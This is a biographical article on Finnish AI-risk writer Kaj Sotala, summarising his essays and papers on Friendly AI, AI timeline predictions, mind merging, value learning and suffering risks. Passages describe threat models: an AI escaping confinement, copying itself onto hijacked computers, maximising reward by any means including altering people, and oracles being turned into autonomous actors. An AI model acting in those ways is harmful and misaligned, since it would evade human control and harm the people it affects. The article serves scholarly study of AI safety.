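# The career of Kaj Sotala, Finnish researcher and writer on AI risk

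## Studies, early writing and posts at the Singularity Institute

Kaj Sotala is a Finnish writer and former researcher on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). According to his profile on the community blog LessWrong, he used to do research for MIRI and for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, and now makes his living from emotion coaching and writing on Substack.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on AI safety. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until January 2013. Its first stated purpose was to create a "Friendly" AI, one with a built-in concern for humanity. In February 2009, Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a site about rationality and AI, using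 his posts from Overcoming Bias, a blog Robin Hanson had started in November 2006, as its first content. The Institute recruited from LessWrong's readers.

### The fourteen objections

In October 2007, before LessWrong existed, Sotala wrote *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, in which he replied one by one to common reasons for dismissing the subject. He used "the Singularity" mostly to mean the creation of minds smarter than humans, and set aside Ray Kurzweil's version, which is about accelerating technological change.

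The third objection is that building a superintelligence to be Friendly is pointless, because it could rewrite itself and remove whatever its makers had put in. Sotala replies that being able to do something is no reason to do it. He writes that he could drive a knife through his own heart, but does not. A parent did not create her own tendency to love her children, yet she has no wish to be rid of it. Every desire comes from somewhere, so having a source is no reason to remove it. People do resent control by others, but Sotala attributes this to evolution, since those under someone else's control tended to leave fewer offspring. A designed mind need not have the same resentment. If the AI's main motivation is to be Friendly, it will not change that goal, because doing so would hinder what it is trying to achieve.

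That is a good argument that an AI would keep its goals, but it applies equally to bad goals. Sotala's conclusion therefore depends on someone having built the AI correctly in the first place, and he had much less to say about how to do that. Answering objection 11, he grants that researchers do not yet know what they should implement, let alone how. He considered Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition the most promising proposal. In it, an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and steers towards that. On the risk that an AI misreads its goals (objection 12), he says only that this is a technical problem that needs to be solved.

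Objection 13 is that AIs could be built only to advise and never to act. Sotala replies that competition would create an immense temptation to remove people from the decisions. If two rival companies or nations each had an AI, one with full control would react much faster than one that collected information and then waited for people to decide what to do with it. He adds that some people would want an independent AI on moral grounds, because an AI that carries out any order could do vast harm, while one that cared for humanity could act without bias. He also argues that as computing power gets cheaper, ever smaller groups can build AIs. Sooner or later somebody will choose not to limit theirs to giving advice, and that more powerful system will dominate the harmless advisor.

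This is a forecast about incentives, unsupported by figures. It assumes that nobody can hold every capable group to the same restraint. An enforceable agreement, or one developer with a very long lead, would weaken the forecast, but Sotala discusses neither possibility in his answer.

He kept the essay online and added to its reading lists, which now include a 2012 paper of his own. In September 2022 he put a notice at the top calling the essay "pretty outdated", since nobody uses the term "Friendly AI" any more, and said he leaves it up mostly for historical value because a few works cite it. He did not use the notice to retract any of the essay's fourteen answers, but some are more dated than others. In the second, he expected AI to come from brain scanning and cheap processing power, or from simulated evolution, and did not mention training on large bodies of data, the method behind today's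 systems.

### Visiting fellow, 2010

The date of Sotala's first comment on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong is not established. Anything he posted on either site in 2008 must have been on Overcoming Bias, because LessWrong opened in February 2009. Sotala's *Academic Papers* lists a 2009 talk at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona, on three factors that mislead people about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and do roughly what humans can. He gave a second talk in the same conference series in Munich in 2010, on how AIs might become dangerous.

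Sotala's first post at the Singularity Institute was as a visiting fellow, from April to July 2010. The Institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, from late 2009, offered room, board and, where needed, airfare, "but no other stipend". Volunteers stayed for between a week and three months. The programme had begun in the summer of 2009 with fifteen LessWrong readers in a large house in Santa Clara, California. Sample projects ranged from decision theory to improving the LessWrong wiki. One, similar to the work Sotala later did for a salary, was to write academic papers that would start a literature on questions such as how fast an AI might gain in ability.

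He kept a travel diary of the stay. In one entry he describes how Yudkowsky was struggling to write a book on rationality without the steady feedback he used to get from blogging, and tried working with people watching him. With Sotala beside him, Yudkowsky broke his daily record for words written, and Sotala agreed to come back for more sessions.

In 2010 Sotala also published *Jokapiraatinoikeus*, a Finnish book on copyright, with Ahto Apajalahti, who was active in the Finnish Pirate Party (Piraattipuolue). The title plays on the Finnish word for the public's right to roam. The party's members' magazine, *Purje 4/2010*, reported that the book was heatedly debated on the opinion pages of *Helsingin Sanomat*, the country's main daily, and that Sotala and Apajalahti took part.

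In December 2010, Sotala asked LessWrong readers how he could make a living while doing research, in a post titled *Best career models for doing research?* He wrote that he wanted to save the world and that academic research was one way to contribute. The usual advice was to get a university job, but he objected that young academics spend years on other people's ideas, while senior ones spend their time on grant applications and, in Finland, compulsory teaching. He proposed a part-time job instead. He estimated that, at the recommended rates for Finnish freelance journalists, one week of paid work a month would support him through three weeks of research. He would be free to choose his topics and could keep earning money separate from thinking, but he would find it harder to meet other researchers and easier to slack off, and journals might be biased against an outsider.

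Several commenters disagreed with him. One thought that would-be independent researchers badly underestimate how much work already exists in their field and how much they would gain from very able colleagues. Another, a postdoctoral researcher about to leave academia, recommended doing a doctorate first because it could provide at least four years of funded research with a fair amount of freedom. This commenter added that a professor might well grant an unpaid affiliation with library access afterwards, which would remove most of the drawbacks Sotala had listed.

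### Research fellow, 2012 to about 2014

He took neither route. The Institute announced two new full-time research fellows in MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), dated 21 September. Alex Altair, in Berkeley, was to make the study of Friendly AI more mathematically rigorous. Sotala would stay in Helsinki and write papers on AI risk strategy. Research fellows were members of staff, whereas the visiting fellowship had been a funded stay.

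The Institute also had research associates, a role between volunteer and staff member. They were unpaid outside researchers whom it helped in small ways, such as with conference travel costs. It is unclear whether Sotala was ever formally one of them, and there is no known announcement of it. In its count of peer-reviewed publications for 2012, the Institute listed his under its research fellows and noted that it had hired him late in the year, but that tells us little about his status in the months before.

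The end of the job is just as poorly documented, and the exact date is unknown. In April 2013 the Institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced that it would shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. This was closer to Altair's work than to Sotala's, though nothing on record connects the change with Sotala's departure. In the spring of 2014 MIRI wrote that he had contributed to a newly published article "during his time as a MIRI researcher", so he had left by then, after less than two years. He may have kept some tie to MIRI after that, since Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, a grant profile for the Future of Life Institute, listed him as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute but with an e-mail address at MIRI's domain.

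### Helsinki degrees and *Bayes Academy*

Sotala studied at the University of Helsinki for much of this period. He took a BA in cognitive science with a minor in computer science, and then an MSc in computer science. He submitted his master's thesis in October 2015, after leaving MIRI.

The thesis grew out of Sotala's interest in educational games. By 2013 he had written a blog post on why he was considering a career in them, claiming that, given enough time, "we could replace our whole educational system with almost nothing but ...". In another post he complained that most of the enthusiasm for such games was about making the drilling of facts less boring, which he thought an improvement but not an ambitious one. In October 2013, *Teaching Bayesian networks by means of social scheming* (Sotala, 2013) set out the design philosophy of his own game.

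Its subject was the Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain things bear on one another. Each node is a variable, arrows run from influencing variables ("parents") to those they influence, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Each node has a table of its probabilities given its parents' values, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

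Sotala wanted to teach how to tell from a network diagram which observations carry information about which other nodes, a property called d-separation. In a three-node network, for example, either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. As long as nobody knows whether the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake has no bearing on whether there was a burglary. Once the alarm is known to have gone off, the same news makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm.

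Sotala (2015) writes in *Bayes Academy* that he first planned the game as something like a life simulator, in which the player would divide time between studying, friends, parties and the mystery of a missing brother. He ran out of time and cut nearly all of it. In *Help me test out my Bayes Academy game*, he asked LessWrong readers to try the result and admitted that the original plans had been "way too ambitious".

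The game that remained was a puzzle about rationing a scarce resource. The player is a student at an academy where a famous professor lectures incomprehensibly. Each lecture appears as a network of nodes that may be true or false. Clicking on an observable node reveals its value and uses one point of energy, and the player has four points a day to spread over three lectures. When the player stops clicking, the game assigns "true" to every node with a probability above one half and "false" to the rest. If more than half of these values are right, the student earns experience points. A student with too few experience points by the next exam is expelled.

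Most nodes follow simple logic. An OR node, for example, is true if at least one of its two parents is true. The game draws it as a square cut into four rectangles, one for each combination of parent values, each sized in proportion to its probability. If the parents have a 25% and a 75% chance of being true, the rectangle where both are false covers 0.75 × 0.25 of the square, or about 19%. The other 81% is green, so the player can judge the odds at a glance. Harder levels add nodes whose value still depends on chance when the parent's value is known.

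In designing the game, Sotala followed the game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman's principle that an action in a good game has visible results and affects what happens later. He also wanted to avoid what one critic of educational games had called "chocolate-coated broccoli", dull lessons with a reward attached. The game therefore has no quizzes, and players have to win by knowing the mathematics. In one of his sample lectures, a single click settles three further nodes and nearly settles a fourth. In another, three separate starting nodes all stand near 50%, and the player may do best to save all their energy for a better lecture.

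He tested the game on volunteers from LessWrong, social media and a few other online groups, who answered the same d-separation questions before and after playing. The test had 26 checkboxes worth one point each, and a blank form scored 11. Of the 195 people who filled in the first form, 42 returned the second, and 34 of those had got the game running. Sotala excluded five of them who already knew the material. The other 29 players' scores changed by between −3 and +10 points, with a median gain of 3 (p = .001), and those who played longer tended to gain more.

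This is modest evidence that the game taught something. There was no control group, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice. Many players dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who got on well with the game, although the median first score was 15 both for those who finished and for everyone who began. Sotala's best point is that the test diagrams looked different from the game's and used a word, "influence", that the game never defined. One exasperated player could see no connection between the test and the game, and Sotala took this as a sign that those who improved had carried over some understanding. He had no follow-up test to show whether it lasted.

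The game failed as entertainment, and Sotala said so plainly. Players found the interface frustrating and the aim unclear, many Mac users could not play at all, and the tutorial guided people through each step without giving them much to think about. He wrote in the conclusion that he was already considering a follow-up, but his list of academic work has no later entry on educational games, and nearly everything on it after 2015 is about AI.

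## Papers with Valpola, Armstrong and Yampolskiy

Sotala published three papers on AI in 2012, while still a student in Helsinki. Two of them, both about minds that run on computers, appeared in the same issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The third was about predictions of when AI will reach human level. In 2013 he published a long survey of ideas for making AI safe.

### Joining minds, with Harri Valpola

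Harri Valpola worked at Aalto University and ZenRobotics, a robotics company in Helsinki. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Sotala and Valpola asked whether technology could connect two or more brains so closely that they became one mind, and what would then happen to personal identity. They gave the example of an economist who merges with a physicist. The merged mind could notice a link between the two fields that neither person would have known to ask about.

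The simplest route is to wire two brains together directly, much as the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, connects the two halves of a single brain. Cutting those fibres leaves two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola reason that joining two brains would do the reverse and leave one conscious process with access to both sets of memories. They thought this would probably take at least millions of connections. The existing devices they cited were an array of 96 electrodes, which had let a paralysed person control a robotic hand, and hearing implants with about twenty. They call the problem "merely one of scaling up", though it would take at least ten thousand times as many connections as the 96-electrode array provided.

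A direct link would also leave the merged mind with only one focus of attention, and if somebody cut the link, each person might lose access to what the other knew. Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to go through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain:

1. Surgeons connect the device to the person's cortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. The brain and the device learn to interpret each other's signals, which takes days at the very least and more probably months or years.
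3. Memories and functions move to the device as the brain ages. If this goes far enough, the whole person ends up there and can move to another computer, which amounts to mind uploading.
4. Two people link their devices. With a standard interface even strangers could do this at once, much as people who share a language can start talking straight away.

This plan assumes that the cortex does roughly the same kind of processing everywhere, so engineers would have only one basic method to copy. As evidence, Sotala and Valpola cite experiments on kittens in which researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part developed visual representations. The plan also assumes that attention works through areas of the cortex competing over what to represent, with support from neighbouring areas deciding the outcome. A device that followed the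 same rule could take part in the competition. The plan further assumes that the cortex can pass memories on to new areas, as the brain already does when it consolidates long-term memories.

The kitten experiments are good evidence that a young cortex is flexible, but Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that adult brains lose much of this flexibility. They also list "Is the basic cortical algorithm really the same everywhere?" among their open questions. They argue that an exocortex is possible in principle, but admit that the paper leaves out most of the engineering.

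The remaining route is to upload people and then join their minds. If one computer runs the brains of both Albert and Bob, a programmer can add a connection between them as easily as one within Albert's brain. Sotala and Valpola expected exocortices to arrive sooner. They also noted that most serious proposals for uploading involve slicing up the original brain to scan it, which many people might not like.

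Sotala and Valpola consider what happens to Albert and Bob if they merge into "Albob". Some philosophers hold that a person survives as long as their memories and thinking carry on. On some versions of this view, Albob is both men. On others, no later person can continue two earlier ones, so Albob is someone new, and Albert and Bob no longer exist. Sotala and Valpola do not choose between these views, but they say that Albob may well feel like both men, since he remembers both lives.

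Sotala and Valpola's bolder claim is that much of humanity might in time stop caring about keeping a separate identity. An upload could copy itself as often as it could pay for the computing power. If the best worker in a profession were a tenth of a percent better than the next and had no objection to copying, employers might all hire copies of that worker. Selection this strong would favour any trait that brought an advantage, including a willingness to merge with other minds if merging helped. Sotala and Valpola give several reasons why it might not. People have secrets and conflicting aims, an enemy could plant a faulty mind to sabotage a merger, and governments might ban the practice. The two returned to the subject in a talk at a consciousness conference in Helsinki in 2015, according to Sotala's list of academic work.

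### The advantages of digital minds

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Sotala asked what would make a mind on a computer more effective than a human one. He used "digital mind" to mean either an upload or an AGI, and sorted their possible advantages into four groups. The byline in MIRI's edition lists him as a research associate, so it seems he did hold that unpaid role before joining the staff.

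The first is hardware. A mind that ran 10% faster than a human would gain more than a month of extra thinking time every year. One with more processors could follow more trains of thought at once, though not necessarily think faster. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from using n processors when a fraction f of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it slightly less than ten times as fast as one.

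Digital minds could also improve themselves by adopting better algorithms, which can matter more than better hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms 43,000. Digital minds could add new mental faculties, such as a sense for computer code that recognises when two differently written programs do the same thing, just as human vision recognises a blue object in different light. They could also change their own motivation, for example by replacing a tired upload with a copy saved while it was fresh.

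Digital minds could also have advantages in co-operation. They could copy themselves onto any suitable hardware, while a human child takes decades to become productive. Copies that shared one goal could co-operate perfectly, even accepting their own deletion if it helped the group. Digital minds could communicate better, for instance by simulating how different listeners might misunderstand a message and adding the necessary caveats. Once one of them had mastered a skill, it could pass the skill to the rest as a ready-made module.

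The last group consists of human weaknesses that a digital mind might not have. People take mental shortcuts. For example, when asked how much a company will grow in five years, they tend to answer with how fast it has grown so far. They imagine other minds, even God's, as human, so they may misjudge what an AI will do. They may also hold beliefs because it is socially useful to do so, such as an exaggerated confidence that attracts allies.

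Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked computers. He assumed a network as large as the biggest that criminals had assembled, computers a hundred times as powerful as those of the time, and a mind that needs 10¹³ calculations per second. The result depends heavily on how much computing power the mind needs. Elsewhere in the paper he cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ calculations per second for an upload, which means the same network could not run even one at full speed.

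He concluded that much depends on how fast hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify. He took seriously the possibility that an AI could become superintelligent within hours or weeks, but thought this scenario might have received too much attention. He thought digital minds could also remain fairly weak for years, until a breakthrough suddenly made them much more powerful.

### Predicting AI, with Stuart Armstrong

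Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) with Sotala. They examined how far to trust predictions about AI, especially predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 were timeline predictions. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the median if several experts had answered.

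Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect predictions of human-level AI to be poor. Research on expertise suggests that experts do best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody making these predictions had that kind of feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", or steady work, from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but a breakthrough is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem unsolved since the nineteenth century. Many people had predicted AI from trends in computing power alone, without showing that no new insight was needed.

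Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular theories about this kind of prediction. One, the "Maes-Garreau law", is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They rejected this theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death.

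The other theory, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, fit the predictions better. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those in failed predictions, and that everyone should be much less certain about timelines. The comparison with failed predictions is weak, though, because a prediction can only have failed by 2012 if it named a fairly early date.

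The comparison between experts and non-experts had a worse problem, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, discovered later. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the dataset did not record who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had arrived at their prediction, and one entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either that an expert was relying on intuition or that a non-expert was relying on experts. There were 62 predictions with that label, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper, and Sotala agreed that the label had probably been mistaken for a record of who was an expert. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore in both groups. Marcus Hutter, a leading AGI theorist, was among the non-experts.

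The mistake invalidated the finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions. Armstrong then sorted the same data by profession and found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups appear to differ, though each includes few people.

MIRI and Sotala describe the damage differently. In a note added to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), MIRI warns that the paper's findings "are based on a dataset error", as if none of them could be trusted. Sotala writes that one conclusion is flawed but that the overall conclusion "remains mostly unaffected", and he thanks Grace for catching the mistake. Sotala's account is more accurate. The wide spread of dates and the test of the Maes-Garreau law do not depend on who was an expert, and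 34 of all 95 predictions were still for 16 to 25 years ahead. But the lost finding appeared in the abstract and was the paper's main reason for thinking that specialists know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive. AI Impacts is less critical of such predictions. It guesses that they are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

Armstrong and Sotala wrote a follow-up with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) looked closely at five cases: the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, John Searle's Chinese room argument, Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that AIs would tend to have. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

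### Surveying the responses, with Roman Yampolskiy

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already written about confining AGI when he and Sotala set out to collect every major proposal for dealing with the risk of catastrophe from AGI. Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, was listed as a third author on an early public draft, but Sotala and Yampolskiy only thank him in the later versions.

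MIRI released the survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, as a technical report in July 2013. In a blog post of the same title, Sotala (2013) called it "the one that I'm the proudest of" among his papers to date. It had 82 pages and over 250 references, and he had done most of the work. An announcement on LessWrong, also under that title, describes him as a "past MIRI researcher", so he had evidently left the staff by then. The physics journal *Physica Scripta* published a revised version online in December 2014 and in its 2015 volume.

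In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that AGIs might gain power slowly, by taking over more and more work, or suddenly, by improving themselves. They argue that AGIs could be dangerous if they were merely indifferent to people rather than hateful, and that human values are too complicated to write down easily. They add that making some AGIs safe does not solve the problem if others can still do great harm. They divide the proposed responses into actions by society, constraints placed on an AGI from outside, and ways of designing the AGI itself.

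| Group | Proposal | Example | Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | Do nothing | Daniel Dennett's view that AGI risk distracts from more immediate threats | Unreasonable, given how uncertain the future of AGI is |
| Society | Integrate AGIs into society | Robin Hanson's idea of laws that both humans and AGIs have an interest in upholding | Needs safe AGIs to enforce the laws, and a slow rise in their power |
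| Society | Regulate research | A treaty under which states restrict research that experts consider dangerous | Worth supporting, though the best method is unclear |
| Society | Enhance humans | Mind uploading | Might buy time |
| Society | Give up the technology | A ban on more powerful computers | Not viable |
| External constraints | Confine the AGI | A sealed virtual world | A useful first defence, but unreliable against superintelligence |
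| External constraints | Have AGIs police one another | A chain of AIs in which each checks a slightly smarter one | Works only if most of them are safe already |
| Internal design | Oracle AI | A system that only answers questions | A useful stepping stone, but too easy to turn into one that acts |
| Internal design | Top-down ethics | Value learning, in which an AI works out what humans value | Among the most important approaches to work on |
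| Internal design | Bottom-up ethics | Rewarding an AGI for ethical choices | Unworkable |
| Internal design | Human-like AGI | Copying the mechanisms of the human brain | Some promise, but less safe than value learning done well |
| Internal design | AGI Nanny | A mildly superhuman AGI that guards the world while people design a better one | Promising, but may not work |
| Internal design | Formal verification | Proof that a change to the AGI will not alter its goals | Very hard, but worth attempting |
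| Internal design | Motivational weaknesses | Goals so easy to satisfy that seizing resources gains the AGI little | Useful, but not enough alone |

Sotala and Yampolskiy's case against relying on oracles develops the one Sotala had made in 2007 about AIs that only give advice, this time with real examples. Trading programs already made decisions too quickly for people to check, and the operators of some missile-defence systems had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Owners of an oracle would face similar pressure to let it act by itself.

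They argue that the reward-based approach fails because the AGI's real goal would be to get as much reward as possible by any means. It would stay safe only while people could prevent it from getting the reward in ways they did not want. Bill Hibbard once proposed such a scheme but withdrew it because the AGI might alter people to maximize their happiness, even against their will.

Value learning has difficulties too. People's wishes change and contradict each other, and people have wishes about their wishes: an addict may want a drug and want not to want it. An AI would therefore have to work out what people would want on reflection, which is hard to define and might take an enormous amount of computing to find. It would also have to behave safely before it had the answer. Sotala and Yampolskiy still considered value learning the most reliable long-term approach if anyone could make it work,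 and Sotala went on to write papers about it.

Their support for regulation is less well argued. They list many of the obstacles themselves: states could develop AGI in secret, nobody can define it precisely, and whoever builds it first might gain a huge advantage. They reject a complete ban largely for the same reasons. They still support regulation because other technologies have come under international regulation and because an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. These are good reasons to try regulation, but they do little to show that it would succeed.

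They also relied on the 2012 prediction paper to argue against doing nothing, reasoning that if experts cannot predict AGI, nobody can be confident that it is far away. The dataset error weakens this argument only slightly, because the argument depends mainly on how much experts disagree and how little feedback they get.

In 2017 Springer reprinted the survey, with minor changes, as two chapters of *The Technological Singularity*. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter cited it as the earlier extensive survey of the subject and thanked Sotala for comments on their review. They wrote that the field had grown significantly since that survey and offered more up-to-date references.

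## Value learning and suffering risks at the Foundational Research Institute

In his survey with Yampolskiy, Sotala had called value learning the most reliable long-term way to make AI safe, if it could be made to work. During 2015 and early 2016 he worked on what human values are, a question that has to come first. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a group concerned with reducing suffering, then approached him, and in 2017 he and Lukas Gloor published a paper there on futures worse than extinction.

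### The concept-learning grant

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, funded the value-learning work. According to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates the announcement to 1 July 2015, with payment due on 1 September. Sotala's grant was $20,000, compared with an average of roughly $190,000.

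The Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023) has an entry on the project, which was to combine a literature review with experiments. Sotala planned to use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to teach an AI "moral concepts", the concepts people use to define their moral values. He also planned to study how much rewards shape the concepts people form.

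Timelines lists him as an FRI grantee, but the Future of Life Institute gives his affiliation as Theiss Research, in La Jolla, California. He had probably not yet joined FRI.

Sotala had written about the idea before the grant, in a paper on concept learning for a 2015 workshop in Austin, Texas, which he announced to LessWrong readers in *My new paper*. He argued that an advanced AI may have to act on concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define rigorously. People learn these concepts anyway, and there is some evidence that the brain forms its concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. An AI built to use similar ones might learn similar concepts. Some readers were puzzled that he wanted to specify what he had just called indefinable. He explained that defining a concept means listing the exact conditions for something to count as an example, while specifying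 it can mean building a system that can learn it. One commenter gave the example of teaching somebody about the moon by pointing at it.

In *Concept Safety* (April 2015), Sotala discussed the idea that there may be one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, so that humans and AIs would arrive at it independently. A commenter thought this followed directly from computer science. Sotala replied that it needed two more assumptions: that the same organisation is best for both brain cells and digital computers, and that the human brain has come close to it. He doubted the first, at least in its literal form. He thought the second probably held for some tasks, such as combining sight and touch, but not for recent ones such as abstract mathematics. An AI might therefore think least like people in the fields where it could most easily outdo them. One remedy he proposed was to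 train the AI so that a program that recognises concepts in human brain data could also find them in the AI.

### A definition of human values

By November 2015 Sotala had turned from concepts in general to values. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, took up a proposal by Daniel Dewey for an AI that is unsure what to value. It considers many utility functions, which are rules that score every outcome, and gives each a probability. It then picks the action a with the highest average score:

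P(U₁) × E[U₁ | a] + P(U₂) × E[U₂ | a] + …

Sotala thought this was a reasonable start but objected that it gives neither people nor the AI a way to judge whether a utility function is correct.

He offered his own answer at a workshop in Phoenix, Arizona, in February 2016. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) begins with a limitation of utility functions, which describe what people choose but not why. In one experiment, three-year-olds could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would get the other one. Many pointed at the five. An observer who looked only at their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

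A list of choices also cannot show how people will apply old values to new circumstances. American law once gave landowners unlimited ownership of the space above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. Sotala suggests that this was acceptable because landowners lost little while everyone gained a new way to travel. An AI that knew only that people had favoured unlimited ownership could not have worked out that the change would be acceptable.

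Sotala builds his alternative on reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A reward is what the learner gets now. The value of a situation s is what it can expect to get from there on:

V(s) = E[total future reward, starting from s]

This depends on how the learner will behave afterwards. A full larder, for instance, has value because it can provide meals later.

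The rewards themselves, in Sotala's account, come from evolution. No animal can observe how its actions affect the number of its descendants, so it cannot aim at that directly. Evolution should instead favour animals that find the right things rewarding. In a formula that Sotala takes from Satinder Singh and colleagues, the best reward function r is the one that maximises

E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent with that reward function, F is its evolutionary fitness, and the average runs over the environments it might face. Singh and colleagues found in simulations that such a function can reward play in "childhood", before the skills it teaches are of any use.

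A learner also needs to recognise which situations are alike. Sotala expects the brain to group them into concepts according to the rewards they tend to lead to. As support, he cites a DeepMind AI that had learned to play 49 Atari games. When researchers examined how it represented *Space Invaders*, they found that it placed game positions of similar value close together, including some that looked quite different on screen.

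He then suggests that the brain stores at least part of this value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. Affect changes with need, as it should if it tracks value. Rats normally dislike an intensely salty taste but start to like it when they are short of salt. Affect also spreads to related situations. Somebody with a fear of snakes may refuse trips to the zoo, and later grow anxious wherever an invitation might come up. Reinforcement learners work in a very similar way, passing the value of a situation back to the situations that lead to it.

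On this account, human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person has therefore come to value for their own sake. An AI could look for a person's sources of reward, map the feelings attached to their concepts, and use the map to rank possible futures. For an unfamiliar future, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it.

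That last step is dangerous because the AI could make almost any future rewarding by altering the person's brain. Sotala proposes that the AI judge its own actions by the same map, and not make any alteration that the person's present values reject. This safeguard is only as reliable as the map. Sotala also allows the AI to nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their existing values permit it. After enough nudging, it would be hard to tell whether a person's approval was still their own.

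The evidence is suggestive at best, because the Atari result concerns an artificial learner and does not show that brains work the same way. Sotala wrote that his framework was still too vague to make new predictions and promised to address this in follow-up work. He also admitted that it did not fully explain why people act against their considered wishes.

There is no sign that he carried out the planned experiments. The 2016 paper credits the grant but contains no experiments. When Kumar profiled him for the Future of Life Institute in September 2016, she described the project without listing any results. Her profile of another grantee, *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), published the same day, listed two papers with computer tests and a survey of hundreds of people, though Evans had received more than eleven times as much money. Sotala's list of academic work includes no later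 paper on value learning. The grant therefore seems to have paid for the theoretical half of the project, and any experiments remain unpublished.

### Moving to FRI

FRI started in July 2013. According to Timelines, Brian Tomasik, a Microsoft employee who had been publishing essays on reducing suffering since 2006, ran a Facebook poll to choose its name. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2018), Sotala described it as the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation, an organisation in the German-speaking countries. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. FRI studied how to reduce suffering over the long term, including suffering that new technologies might cause.

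In the same interview, Sotala linked his departure from MIRI's staff to its turn towards mathematics, a connection MIRI did not make in its own announcements. He said that technical and mathematical research "wasn't exactly my strength", so he and MIRI parted ways and he went back to finish his master's degree. After he graduated, FRI contacted him because it had noticed his writing.

Sotala's starting date at FRI is not on record. He submitted his thesis in October 2015, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) still describes him as a MIRI research associate in February 2016. The earliest known mention of him at FRI is Kumar's profile that September, so he most likely joined during 2016. By June 2018 the Future of Life Institute was introducing him as an "associate researcher" at FRI. It did not explain the title, and it is unclear whether the post was full-time or salaried. The title resembles that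 of his unpaid MIRI affiliation, but the terms may have differed.

### Fates worse than extinction

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that a superintelligence could cause outcomes worse than human extinction, which writers on AI risk had mostly treated as the worst case. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach that scale because humanity might one day settle tens of millions of galaxies, and by one published estimate a single star could support 10²⁵ minds.

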